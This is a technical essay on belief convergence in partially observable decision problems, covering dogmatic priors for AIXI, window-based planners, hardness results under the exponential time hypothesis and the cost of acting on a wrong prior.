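In 1971, Hiroshi Kunita published a proof that beliefs settle down in a related problem with a noisy sensor, but the proof relied on a step that fails in the ring. The state in the distant future alone gives no information about the first state, and the readings alone don't distinguish state 1 from state 3. Together they determine the first state exactly, since one can count the changes between odd and even and go back that many places around the ring. Inferring that the two are equally uninformative together is therefore a mistake. Baxendale and colleagues quote the mathematician David Williams, who wrote that this kind of step "tripped up even Kolmogorov and Wiener". They also show that Kunita's conclusion holds for finitely many states if the sensor is noisy.

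A later test settles Blackwell's question for finitely many states. It uses a table for each reading, listing the probabilities of moving from state i to state j and then getting that reading. Multiplying the tables for a sequence of readings gives a single table that turns any prior into the final belief, apart from rescaling. If all its non-zero rows are proportional to one another, every prior that allows those readings leads to the same final belief. Kochman and Reeds proved in 2006 that it is sufficient for some sequences to bring the rescaled product arbitrarily close to such a table, and Chigansky and van Handel proved that this is also necessary. In the ring, the rows for states 1 and 3 always lead to opposite states, so no product comes close to such a table.

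### How noise restores agreement

If the sensor is sometimes wrong, the agents lose count of how often the state has advanced, and their beliefs converge. For example, if the state is odd and the next two readings are "even" and "odd", the state may have advanced twice, or it may have stayed where it was while the sensor made a mistake. For error rates of up to about 14 per cent, the expected distance between their beliefs after n further readings is 0.4(1 − e)ⁿ⁻¹, where e is the error rate.

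| Sensor | Steps until the expected distance is at most 0.01 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 37 |
| Wrong 5% of the time | 73 |
| Wrong 1% of the time | 369 |
| Never wrong | Never |

A more accurate sensor brings the two beliefs together faster in the tiger problem, but here it keeps them apart for longer. Both agents end up split evenly between opposite states. They don't get there by learning who was right, because states 1 and 3 produce the same distribution of readings even when the sensor is noisy. If the agent with 0.9 on state 1 had the correct prior, the noise has only made it lose that information.

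The general condition for convergence with a noisy sensor is detectability, which requires that a difference between two priors disappear on its own if observations never reveal it. *Observability and nonlinear filtering* (van Handel, 2007) proves that, for a finite chain an agent watches in continuous time through Gaussian noise, the beliefs converge almost surely for every true prior and every prior that covers it if and only if the model is detectable. *Converse Results on Filter Stability Criteria and Stochastic Non-Linear Observability* (McDonald and Yüksel, 2018) reports a similar characterisation for finite models in which every observation is possible in every state.

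An agent's beliefs, averaged over everything it might observe, must equal the distribution it would have predicted without observing anything. If two priors imply the same probabilities for observations, both agents average over the same distribution. The expected distance between their beliefs is therefore at least the distance between their no-observation predictions, so the beliefs can't converge unless those predictions do.

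To prove that detectability is sufficient, van Handel divides the states into groups that the chain never leaves after entering, plus any states that it eventually leaves for good. Detectability guarantees that the observations eventually reveal which group the chain is in. Within a group, the chain forgets its starting point, and the result of Baxendale and colleagues completes the proof.

The four-state ring is detectable, because any difference between two priors that the sensor can't reveal would shrink by at least half every two steps without observations. The beliefs fail to converge only because the sensor makes no errors, an exception that van Handel points out. Golowich and colleagues summarise the theorem as saying that beliefs in a finite model converge if and only if the model is detectable. This summary omits the condition about noise, and the ring is a counterexample to it.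 A designer who simulates a perfect sensor can therefore find a persistent disagreement that would disappear on a real robot with a noisy sensor.

### When the agent stops looking

So far, we have assumed that both agents see the same observations. But an agent that chooses its own actions also influences what it observes, and it may never take the actions that would show whether its prior is wrong.

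Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers in each round. The known lever always pays 0.5. The other one is either good and always pays 1, or bad and always pays 0, so a single pull reveals which. Let p be the prior probability that it is good and β the discount factor. Sticking with the known lever is worth 0.5/(1 − β). Trying the other one is worth 1/(1 − β) if it is good. If it is bad, the agent gets nothing in the first round and returns to the known lever, for a total of 0.5β/(1 − β). Trying it is worthwhile if

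p + (1 − p) × 0.5β > 0.5, or p > (1 − β)/(2 − β)

At a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is 0.091, so an agent with a prior of 0.15 tries the unknown lever and one with a prior of 0.05 doesn't. If the unknown lever is good, the first agent's belief jumps to 1. The second agent learns nothing from the known lever, so it never switches. Its belief stays at 0.05, and the gap between the two agents' beliefs grows from 0.10 to 0.95.

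Both priors give the truth positive probability, and the sensor is perfect. If the second agent saw the first agent's payout, it would immediately agree with the first. It never discovers its error because it correctly predicts everything it sees, which is a payment of 0.5 in each round.

The threshold for exploring falls as the agent becomes more patient, from 0.33 at a discount factor of 0.5 to 0.0099 at 0.99, but it never reaches zero as long as the agent discounts the future at all. A uniform prior over "good" and "bad" gives "good" a probability of 0.5, which is always above the threshold. But if the designer lists nineteen ways for the lever to be bad and one for it to be good, a uniform prior gives "good" a probability of 0.05, and an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 never touches the lever.

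Noisy payments can prevent even an agent that begins by exploring from learning that a lever is good. Suppose a good lever pays 1 with probability 0.7, a bad one pays 1 with probability 0.3, and otherwise they pay nothing. At a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to give up on the lever once the probability that it is good falls below 0.23. An agent that starts at 50/50 gives up after two more failures than successes. Even if the lever is good, there is an 18 per cent chance that this eventually happens. The agent then returns permanently to the known lever, and its belief that the other lever is good stays at 0.16.

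Economists call this incomplete learning. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Michael Rothschild (1974) treated pricing as a bandit problem, in which a shop doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price. If the shop chooses from a finite set of prices, it may never learn the true demand, even under an optimal policy. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, extended the analysis to a much wider range of actions. They show that under general conditions an agent's beliefs converge to a limit, but whether an optimal policy leads them to the truth depends on the problem.

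### Priors that enforce a policy

The lever that always pays 1 or 0 becomes more forbidding if there is a third possibility, that pulling it breaks the machine and the agent never receives anything again. Give "good", "bad" and "trap" a probability of 1/3 each. Measured as an average payment per round, with later rounds discounted, trying the lever is worth

(1 + 0.5β + 0)/3

This is less than 0.5 for every discount factor below 1, so an agent with a uniform prior will never try the lever, however patient it is.

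Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, apply the same idea to AIXI, a theoretical Bayesian agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment and maximises expected discounted reward. Its prior is "universal", meaning that it gives each of these environments a positive probability. A common version gives more weight to environments that a short program can describe, but program length depends on the programming language. For pure prediction, the choice of language changes the number of errors by at most a constant, but Leike and Hutter show that there is no such guarantee for an agent that acts.

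They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and construct a "dogmatic" prior as follows:

1. Choose any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and any universal prior.
2. Define a punishing environment. It behaves exactly as the original prior predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy, and pays nothing forever after the first departure from it.
3. Mix the two, with weights in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small number. The result is still a universal prior, because it leaves every environment with a positive probability.

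While the agent follows the policy, the punishing environment and the original prior make identical predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights. With ε = 0.05, the agent always gives the punishing environment a probability of 0.952. Departing from the policy is worth at most the remaining 0.048, even if it would earn the highest possible reward in every other case. The agent therefore keeps following the policy as long as the original prior predicts an average reward of more than 0.05 from following it.

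A dogmatic prior can make an agent do worse than chance. Suppose a game pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and the prior commits the agent to a policy that gets every third bit right. The agent earns an average of 1/3 per round, while random guessing earns 1/2. In a bandit problem, an agent can get stuck on any lever with a positive expected payment, and in a POMDP it can get stuck in any loop with a positive expected reward. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adapts the proof to classes of environments that don't contain the Bayesian mixture itself. The adapted proof pairs every environment with a copy that punishes departures from the chosen policy, and makes the copy much more probable.

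Leike and Hutter also construct a prior under which nothing the agent does seems to matter. Suppose there are two actions and the agent cares only about the first m steps. The prior gives equal probability to every way of swapping the two actions' effects at each of those steps. Whatever has happened so far, both actions are then equally likely to have any given effect, so every policy is optimal. Like the uniform prior over histories, this prior spreads probability so evenly that past experience doesn't help the agent choose its next action.

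### Should the agent explore anyway?

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the programming languages behind their examples are unnatural, so one might object that nobody would choose such a prior. But it is hard to say what makes a language unnatural. A designer could require that programs be easy to translate between the chosen language and some standard one. With ε = 0.05, translating from the standard language into the dogmatic one takes at most five extra bits. Translating the other way takes roughly as many bits as describing the policy, plus a constant. Doing nothing is a short policy to describe, so this test would do little to exclude a dogma in favour of it. The test also leaves open which language should be the standard.

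Restricting the environments helps more. Leike and Hutter note that a Bayes-optimal agent eventually acts optimally in ergodic Markov decision processes, where the agent sees the state and no mistake is permanent, if its effective planning horizon grows without limit. Patience also matters in the two-lever example, which has no traps. An agent with a prior of 0.05 will try the unknown lever once its discount factor exceeds 0.947, and for any positive prior some discount factor is high enough. But these results don't cover a robot that can't recover from going down the stairs, even if its designer assumes it can.

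Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Tor Lattimore's 2013 algorithm BayesExp does this, and the average gap between its performance and the optimum goes to zero in every computable environment, for any universal prior. Leike and Hutter object that it has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee is also limited because it compares the agent with the best possible performance from its current position, so an agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap satisfies it easily.

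Thompson sampling is a less drastic way to explore, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites it as a remedy for bad universal priors. In 2016 Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proved that a version of it is asymptotically optimal even in partially observable environments with traps, meaning that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best value available from its current position goes to zero. The result holds if the class of environments is countable, the prior gives the true environment a positive probability, and the agent follows each sampled model for a full effective horizon before it draws another.

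In the example with two kinds of lever, a Thompson sampler with a prior of 0.05 on "good" draws "good" in about one round in twenty and then tries the lever. The chance that it hasn't tried the lever after 90 rounds is 1 per cent. With the uniform prior over "good", "bad" and "trap", it has a 1/3 chance of trying the lever in the first round. If the lever is a trap, the agent earns nothing from then on, but it is still optimal in the theorem's sense.

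Leaving the unknown lever alone can also be reasonable. With a prior of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent expects a total reward of 5 from the known lever and 4.78 from trying the unknown one. If 5 in 100 such levers really are good, an agent that never tries them will do better on average than one that always does. Anyone who calls the agent's refusal a mistake must therefore hold a different prior or know something the agent doesn't.

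The strength of this defence depends on the prior. Leike and Hutter show that, for any chosen margin, there is a universal prior under which "do nothing" comes within that margin of the highest expected reward. AIXI's Pareto optimality does not help. It means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one, but every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards it and punishes a given rival. The 0.05 is a good reason not to pull this lever if it comes from records of similar levers, but not if it comes from listing nineteen kinds of bad lever and one kind of good one. Nothing that happens to the agent will ever reveal which of these the 0.05 came from.

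## Algorithms that restart from or mix in a uniform belief

An agent with a dogmatic prior never corrects it. When observations do correct the prior, the agent's belief 30 steps ago may hardly affect its belief now. A planner can then save work by replacing the earlier belief with a convenient one, such as the uniform belief.

### Planning over short windows

Exact planning is expensive because the best action can depend on everything the agent has seen. With A actions, O observations and H steps, there are about (OA)^H possible histories. A planner can instead lay a grid over the set of beliefs, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of states. Golowich and colleagues use a table indexed by the last L actions and observations, which form a window. Their algorithm needs a correct model and works as follows:

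1. For each possible window, place the uniform belief L steps back and update it on the window's actions and observations. In the first L steps the window reaches back to the start, so the planner uses the true prior.
2. Begin at the last step and work backwards. For each window and each action, use the approximate belief to predict the next observation. Add the expected reward to the expected value of the next window, which drops the oldest action and observation and gains the newest.
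3. Store the best action for each window.

To act, the agent only has to look up its last L actions and observations in a table with (OA)^L entries for each step. The running time is H(OA)^L times a polynomial in S, A and O.

The tiger problem has three actions and two sounds, so OA = 6. In the infinite-horizon version, opening a door puts the tiger behind a random door, so the approximate belief is exact until the agent has listened more than L times in a row. With L = 2 and a discount factor of 0.75, the planner's policy is to open a door when the last two sounds agree. If the agent hears "left, right, right", the window leaves out the first sound, so the agent assigns a probability of 0.97 to the tiger being on the right and opens the left-hand door. The correct probability is 0.85, at which opening that door has an expected immediate reward of −6.5.

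| Window length | Number of windows | Planner's estimate of its reward | Actual expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 2.24 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 216 | 1.93 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 1.98 | 1.82 |
| Unlimited (exact belief) | – | 1.93 | 1.93 |

A 50/50 belief is correct at the start of every round here, so the whole loss comes from forgetting earlier sounds. The planner's estimates are a poor guide to that loss. With a window of two, the estimate is higher than any policy can achieve, and with a window of three, it matches the optimum to two decimal places even though the policy earns less. A designer should therefore test the finished policy in a simulation that tracks the true state.

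### How long the window has to be

If each reward lies between 0 and 1, an error in the belief at one step can distort the planner's estimate of future reward by at most the size of the error times the number of remaining steps. Over a run of H steps, these distortions add up to at most H² times the belief error. This bound applies twice, to the estimated value of the best policy and to that of the planner's own policy. To come within ε of the best total reward, the planner therefore needs an expected belief error of at most ε/(2H²), measured as a sum of absolute differences.

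This is why the rate of convergence matters so much. At the slower rate that Even-Dar and colleagues had proved, the window would have to be longer than the run itself. With the exponential rate, a sufficient length is

L = C γ⁻⁴ log(SH/ε)

for some constant C. The running time is then H(OA)^L with this L in the exponent. Computer scientists call such a time quasipolynomial, because the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a size n of 1,000, n^(log n) is about 10²¹, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

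Even 10²¹ steps is far too many for most purposes. Suppose the tiger game lasts 1,000 steps, with rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the designer accepts a total shortfall of 10. The permitted belief error is then 10/2,000,000. By exact calculation, the agent needs a window of 33 sounds to get below that error, which means about 5 × 10²⁵ windows. The guarantee must hold for every policy and every reward function, whereas in the discounted game above a window of three earned 93 per cent of the optimum.

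Golowich and colleagues also give a version that replaces γ⁻⁴ with γ⁻² but adds a second logarithm to the exponent. This version is better for weak sensors. Both versions limit only the average error. For some observable problems this limitation is unavoidable, because any set of beliefs that comes close to every belief the agent might reach must be at least exponentially large.

The table also grows with the number of states, because observability requires at least as many possible readings as states. With 1,000 rooms and four actions, there are at least 64 billion windows of length three.

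### Forgetting through the transitions

Mixing of the states, like a sensor, can make an old belief irrelevant. Ali Devran Kara and Serdar Yüksel had already shown that policies with a short memory can be nearly optimal. Golowich and colleagues say their work differs mainly in its assumptions, since the earlier result requires the states to mix strongly under every action.

The two approaches suit different problems. In the standard tiger game, the tiger stays put while the agent listens, so correcting a wrong belief depends on the sensor. If the agent is instead deaf and the tiger switches doors with probability 0.3 at each step, the sensor has γ = 0 and observability gives no guarantee. But the factor α from McDonald and Yüksel's bound is 0.4, and after ten steps a restart from the uniform belief is within about 0.0001 of the correct belief. A short window is enough in this case because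 the tiger's earlier position soon reveals little about its current one.

Some planning problems are easy for reasons unrelated to forgetting. In 1996, Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko gave a polynomial-time approximate planner for problems in which each state always produces the same observation and only a few states share any one observation. The four-state ring with the perfect odd-or-even sensor meets these conditions, even though the beliefs of agents with different priors never converge in it.

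### Mixing in a little of the uniform belief

The window planner assumes a correct model. Even-Dar and colleagues used the uniform distribution to protect an agent whose model is slightly wrong. Suppose an agent assumes the tiger never moves, but it changes doors about once in 1,000 steps. After 20 sounds from the left, the agent's odds on "left" are about 10¹⁵ to 1. If the tiger then moves, the agent needs 20 sounds from the right just to return to 50/50.

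Their remedy is to change the prediction step. After the usual update, the agent mixes in a small share η of the uniform belief:

new belief = (1 − η) × predicted belief + η × uniform belief

With η = 0.001, neither door's probability can be below 0.0005 just before each sound. Five sounds from the right are enough to make the agent believe the tiger is more likely to be there, however long it has been hearing the tiger on the left. But the agent can never be more than about 99.99 per cent sure of either door. The rule would be the exact filter if the state jumped to a random place with probability η at every step.

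Let Z be the expected KL divergence of the agent's belief from the correct one. Three things affect it at each step:

- Errors in the transition model add at most ε_T, the largest KL divergence between the true and assumed transition probabilities from any state.
- Mixing adds at most η log S, because no belief is further than log S from uniform.
- The observation removes at least αZ², apart from an allowance of 3γ√ε_O for errors in the sensor model, where ε_O is defined like ε_T.

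Together these give

Z′ ≤ Z + ε − αZ²

with ε = ε_T + η log S + 3γ√ε_O and α = γ² / (2 log²(S/η)).

The α term comes from the same inequalities as the earlier convergence rates. Mixing keeps every probability at least η/S, so if the divergence is Z, the sum of absolute differences is at least Z/log(S/η). The observation then reduces the divergence by at least (γ × that sum)²/2.

The bound stops falling when the gain and the loss are equal, at αZ² = ε. This gives a fixed point of

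Z* = √(ε/α) = log(S/η) √(2ε) / γ

Z stays below this value if it starts below, and falls towards the value if it starts above. So in the long run the agent's prior no longer affects the guarantee, but an imperfect model leaves a permanent error.

The share η appears in both parts of the formula. A large share blurs the belief at every step. A small one lets probabilities become so low that the agent takes a long time to correct them. Take 1,000 states, γ = 0.7, a transition error of 0.001 and a correct sensor model:

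| Share of the uniform belief, η | Long-run limit on KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.16 |
| 0.001 | 2.48 |
| 0.00014 | 1.42 |
| 0.00001 | 1.22 |
| 0.000000001 | 1.77 |

Even-Dar and colleagues suggest mixing in a uniform share of η = ε_T/log S, which makes the loss from mixing equal to the loss from the transition error. Here the share is 0.00014, and the resulting limit is within 17 per cent of the best in the table. Too small a share worsens the limit much less than too large a share, since the share enters the first factor only through a logarithm.

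An agent that ignored every observation and always held the uniform belief would have a divergence of at most 6.9, so a share of 0.01 is barely worthwhile. Errors in the sensor model are worse, because they enter the limit through a square root. A sensor error of 0.001, about the size of the error in believing that an 85 per cent accurate sensor is 86.5 per cent accurate, would raise the limit in the fourth row from 1.22 to 9.7 and make the guarantee worthless. The agent may do much better in practice, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

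The guaranteed recovery is slow too. With the share in the fourth row and a uniform prior, the recursion takes about 600 steps to bring the limit from 6.9 to 2. The exponential convergence theorem doesn't help, because it compares two agents that share a correct model.

Xavier Boyen and Daphne Koller found in 1998 that errors in a tracked belief stay bounded if the transitions mix quickly. Even-Dar and colleagues rely on the observations instead, because a designer can often add a better sensor but can rarely change the transitions.

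### When the agent has to learn the model

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can't update a uniform belief through a window. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, avoid this step by treating the window itself as the state. The agent can see its window, so it can count how often each window and action lead to each next observation, then plan with the resulting estimates as though it faced an ordinary Markov decision process. These estimates don't refer to hidden states, so the label-switching problem doesn't arise.

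The counts still depend on a starting distribution, because two agents can see the same window after beginning it in different rooms, and what usually comes next will then differ. The distribution of states that the agent's exploration produces L steps back therefore replaces the uniform restart, which is consistent with this paper's definition of the approximate belief because that definition allows any starting distribution. Unlike a uniform belief, which covers every state automatically, this distribution covers only the states that the agent visits, so the agent has to visit every state it can reach without being able to see which ones it has visited.

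Golowich and colleagues look at the whole distribution of observations that each policy produces at a given step, since collecting every possible observation isn't enough if a single state can produce them all. They choose a small set of policies, called a barycentric spanner, such that the distribution for any other policy is a weighted sum of theirs. The weights may be negative, but their size is limited.

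To see why this works, suppose the set has S policies, all weights lie between −1 and 1, and some other policy reaches a storeroom with probability p. Under observability, two different combinations of states can't produce the same observation distribution, so the same weighted sum must hold for the hidden states. Then p is at most the sum of the S policies' probabilities of reaching the storeroom, so at least one of them must reach it with probability p/S or more. With ten states, if any policy can reach the storeroom 20 per cent of the time, a policy in the set reaches it at least 2 per cent of the time.

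The agent can compute such a set only from its current estimates, which are unreliable for places it has not yet explored. The algorithm, BaSeCAMP, therefore alternates between computing policies from an inaccurate model and using them to collect data that improve the model. It learns a near-optimal policy in quasipolynomial time and a quasipolynomial number of episodes. Earlier methods with comparable guarantees typically assumed access to an "oracle", a subroutine for a planning problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

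### Which hardness results still stand

In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-hard, so a fast general planner would give a fast algorithm for every problem solvable with polynomial memory, including all of NP. Later work extended the hardness result to planners that only have to come within a constant of the best total reward. For infinite-horizon discounted problems, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy reaches a given value. These results don't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Assuming observability doesn't contradict them, because the assumption excludes the hardest cases. In Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's simpler construction, for example, the agent gets no information about the state.

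For observable problems, Golowich and colleagues proved a lower bound that nearly matches their algorithm's running time, assuming the exponential time hypothesis. This hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero, where 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to n variables satisfies a list of clauses with three entries each.

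The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a POMDP. The state contains a randomly chosen clause, and the agent sets the variables in blocks. At each step the sensor reveals the full state with probability γ and otherwise gives a random reading. With 400 variables and γ = 0.25, each action sets ten variables, so there are 1,024 actions and a round lasts 40 steps. An agent that learns the clause in time can satisfy just that clause. But in about one round in 100,000 the sensor never reveals the state, and then only an assignment that satisfies every clause is safe. If such an assignment exists, the agent can succeed in every round. If not, there are enough rounds that its chance of getting through all of them is at most 1/2.

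The number of variables in this construction is roughly proportional to (log K)²/γ, where K is the size of the POMDP. A planner that ran in time K raised to an exponent growing more slowly than (log K)/γ would therefore solve 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allows. The bounds still left a gap in how the running time depends on γ.

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), in Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2^O(n log log n/√log n), up to a polynomial factor. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both results have proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) points to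 a later, self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

The lower bound for observable planning is therefore no longer supported, though it may still be true. Fortnow makes the same point on Computational Complexity about other results that assumed the hypothesis. OpenAI's new algorithm doesn't speed up planning, because the construction turns 3-SAT into planning and not the reverse. It has no practical effect on 3-SAT either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

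A weaker form of the lower bound still holds, because the construction is valid. For a fixed γ, a polynomial-time planner would solve 3-SAT in time 2^O(√n). With a million variables and ignoring constants, the exponent would be 1,000, compared with several hundred thousand for the new algorithm. If 3-SAT can't be solved in time 2^O(√n), then observable planning has no polynomial-time algorithm. But the refutation removes the reason to think that the planner's exponent must grow as fast as log K, so a moderately faster planner may be possible.

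Golowich and colleagues proved a second lower bound for sensors that distinguish every pair of states but not every pair of beliefs. This bound also assumes the hypothesis, but its POMDP is only polynomially larger than the formula. A quasipolynomial planner for these problems would therefore solve 3-SAT in time 2^O((log n)^c) for some constant c, which is fast enough to give subexponential algorithms for every problem in NP. Fortnow says the October result doesn't come close to this.

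## What acting on a wrong prior costs

An agent has to act before its observations have corrected its prior. The mismatch cost measures the resulting loss. Under the true prior, it is the expected cost of the policy that is optimal for the agent's prior, minus the lowest expected cost that any policy could achieve. Most work on the subject minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. In the tiger problem, rewards can be converted to costs by subtracting each reward from 10, which gives costs between 0 and 110 per step.

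### The basic bound

Write J(b, π) for the expected discounted cost of policy π when b is the true prior. Let q be the agent's prior, π_q the policy that is optimal for q, and π_b the one that is optimal for b. The mismatch cost is J(b, π_q) − J(b, π_b), which equals

[J(b, π_q) − J(q, π_q)] + [J(q, π_q) − J(q, π_b)] + [J(q, π_b) − J(b, π_b)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because π_q is the best policy for q. Each of the other two compares a single policy under two priors. The cost of a fixed policy is linear in the prior, and from any starting state it lies between 0 and c_max/(1 − β), where c_max is the highest cost of a step and β is the discount factor. If the priors are close in total variation, both brackets must therefore be small. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control*, obtain

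mismatch cost ≤ 4 × c_max/(1 − β) × total variation distance

With costs of up to 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.95 and a distance of 0.05, the limit is 4 out of a possible 20.

Since costs here are never negative, the 4 in the formula can be replaced by 2. A simple game reaches this smaller limit. In every round, an agent guesses which of two doors hides a prize that never moves. Each wrong guess costs 1, and the agent never learns whether it guessed correctly. If the prize is on the left with probability 0.55 and the agent's prior for "left" is just under 0.5, it always picks the right-hand door. Its expected cost is 11, compared with 9 for always picking the left.

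In the tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.75, the bound is far above the actual loss. The table assumes that the tiger is actually equally likely to be behind either door, and it uses the version of the formula with a 2.

| Agent's prior for "left" | Distance from the truth | Mismatch cost | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.14 | 0 | 123 |
| 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 150 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 4.10 | 264 |
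| 0.95 | 0.45 | 45.48 | 396 |

The bound rises in proportion to the distance. The loss stays at zero until the agent's plan changes, and it jumps when the agent stops listening.

The direction of the error matters too. An agent that starts at 0.99 when the truth is 50/50 loses 45.48, while one that starts at 50/50 when the truth is 0.99 loses only 8.42, mostly by listening when it didn't need to. The total variation distance is 0.49 in both cases, so any bound that uses only this distance is the same for both.

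The bound holds even if the agent's prior does not cover every possible starting state. An agent that rules out a state with a true probability of 0.01 may never recover if the world starts there, but that happens in only about one run in 100, so the average loss stays small.

### Priors estimated from samples

Designers often estimate a prior by recording where earlier runs began. With S states and n recorded starts, the expected total variation distance between the observed frequencies and the true distribution is at most ½√((S − 1)/n). Reducing this bound to 0.05 takes 300 records for four states and about 100,000 for a thousand.

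When the state varies over a continuous range, more records may not help, because the recorded positions converge to the true distribution only in the weak sense. Weak convergence ensures that averages converge for continuous functions of the state, but a policy's cost can be discontinuous if the policy responds abruptly to a tiny difference in the state.

Kara and Yüksel give an example with an object that is at position 0.5 or position 1, with equal probability. A sensor reports only whether the position is below 0.5, and the agent's loss is the squared error of its guess. If the agent's prior wrongly puts the first position at 0.49 instead of 0.5, the agent becomes certain that the object is at 1, because the sensor always reports "not below". Its average loss is then 0.125. With the correct prior, it would guess 0.75 and have an average loss of 0.0625. The average loss is still 0.125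 if the wrong position is 0.4999 instead of 0.49.

Another of their examples uses a sensor that reports the exact position half the time and a random position otherwise. The true prior is uniform between 0 and 1, while the agent's prior puts all its weight on every other stripe of a fine grid. The agent's cost stays about 19 per cent above the optimum however fine the stripes are, because the agent dismisses every reading that falls in a stripe its prior rules out.

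A prior made of recorded positions does worse with this sensor. A new reading almost never matches a recorded position exactly, so the agent concludes that the sensor has failed, ignores the reading and guesses the average of its records. With many records, its expected squared error approaches 0.083, a third more than the 0.0625 it could achieve. The total variation distance between its prior and the true distribution is 1 however many records it has.

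There are two remedies. If the true prior has a density, the designer can estimate it with an estimator that converges in total variation. The other remedy relies on the sensor. Kara and Yüksel prove that weak convergence is enough when nearby states produce nearly the same distribution of readings, as they do with Gaussian noise. Costs must also be bounded and continuous, the set of actions compact, and the transitions continuous in the state and action. Under these conditions, the mismatch cost goes to zero as records accumulate. The failures above require perfectly sharp sensors, which are more common in simulations than on robots.

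### Where the loss comes from

The basic bound takes no account of learning. McDonald and Yüksel bring it in by cutting a run at some step n and splitting the mismatch cost into three parts:

- Early wrong actions: the difference between what the two agents pay before step n.
- A worse situation: the early actions may have left the agent somewhere from which even perfect play costs more.
- Continuing belief error: after step n the agent may still plan with a wrong belief.

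We can split the run after one action for the tiger agent that starts at 0.99 when the truth is 50/50. This agent opens a door, for an average reward of −45, while an agent with the correct prior listens for −1, so the first action accounts for 44 points of the loss. Listening also gives the second agent useful information, so its position is then worth 3.91, compared with 1.93 for the first agent, which faces a new game. After discounting, this difference adds 1.48. The third part of the loss is zero because opening the door resets the tiger and both agents' models include this reset. The total loss is 45.48.

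The loss divides differently for an agent that starts at 0.80. It listens first, as it should, so both agents are then in the same situation. The whole loss of 4.10 comes from belief error, because the agent now opens the right-hand door after a single sound from the left. If the cut were made later, more of this loss would be counted as early wrong actions.

If the aim is to minimise the long-run average cost per step, early mistakes make no difference on their own. If the filter is also stable under every policy, belief errors fade too. Only the second part remains, and McDonald and Yüksel show that

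average mismatch cost ≤ highest optimal average cost − lowest optimal average cost

where the highest and lowest are over all priors. Without filter stability, their limit is 4 × c_max × total variation distance. In the tiger problem, any agent can open a door and start a new game, so the optimal average is the same for every prior and the mismatch cost is zero. The agent that started at 0.99 loses its 45 points only once.

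The formula can also overstate the mismatch cost. Suppose a robot starts on one of two floors and cannot leave it. The best average cost is 0.2 on one floor and 0.5 on the other, so the theorem permits a mismatch cost of 0.3. But if the robot soon learns which floor it is on, and no early mistake is permanent, its actual mismatch cost is zero.

With discounting, early mistakes count. McDonald and Yüksel assume that the expected distance between beliefs shrinks by at least a factor α at every step. Let d be the largest difference between the optimal costs for any two priors, as a fraction of c_max/(1 − β). Their bound, with one term for each part, amounts to

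c_max/(1 − β) × [(1 − βⁿ) + βⁿd + 4βⁿαⁿ]

for whichever n makes it smallest. Take costs of up to 1, a discount factor of 0.95, d = 0.05 and α = 0.68, the rate from the earlier example of a tiger that often switches doors. The best cut is at n = 9, and the limit is 7.4 + 0.6 + 1.6 = 9.6 out of 20. This holds for any wrong prior that covers the truth, however distant. Kara and Yüksel's bound is better when the distance is below 0.12.

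Most of the 9.6 comes from the first term, which is calculated using the worst case for every action before the cut. For a more patient agent, the limit is a smaller share of the maximum cost. With a discount factor of 0.99 and d = 0.01, it is about 15 per cent instead of 48.

The discounted mismatch cost is exactly zero, even without filter stability, if the optimal cost is the same for every prior, including those that are certain of one state. The agent's policy achieves this common cost on average over its own prior, and no policy can do better from any single state, so it must achieve the same cost from every state that the prior allows. This condition is demanding because it makes knowing the starting state worthless, whereas in the tiger problem that knowledge is worth 9.52.

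### Thompson sampling with good and bad priors

The bounds so far concern agents that plan optimally for their prior. They don't cover Thompson sampling, which acts on a single model drawn from the current belief. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, measured its loss by regret, the expected shortfall over T rounds from always taking the best action. They considered two actions and two possible models, and let p be the prior probability of the true one:

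| Prior | Order of the worst-case regret | At T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (small p) | √(T/p) | 1,000 at p = 0.01 |
| Good (p near 1) | √((1 − p)T) | 10 at p = 0.99 |

These figures leave out constants. The upper bounds also assume that a single reward can change the odds between the models by at most a fixed factor.

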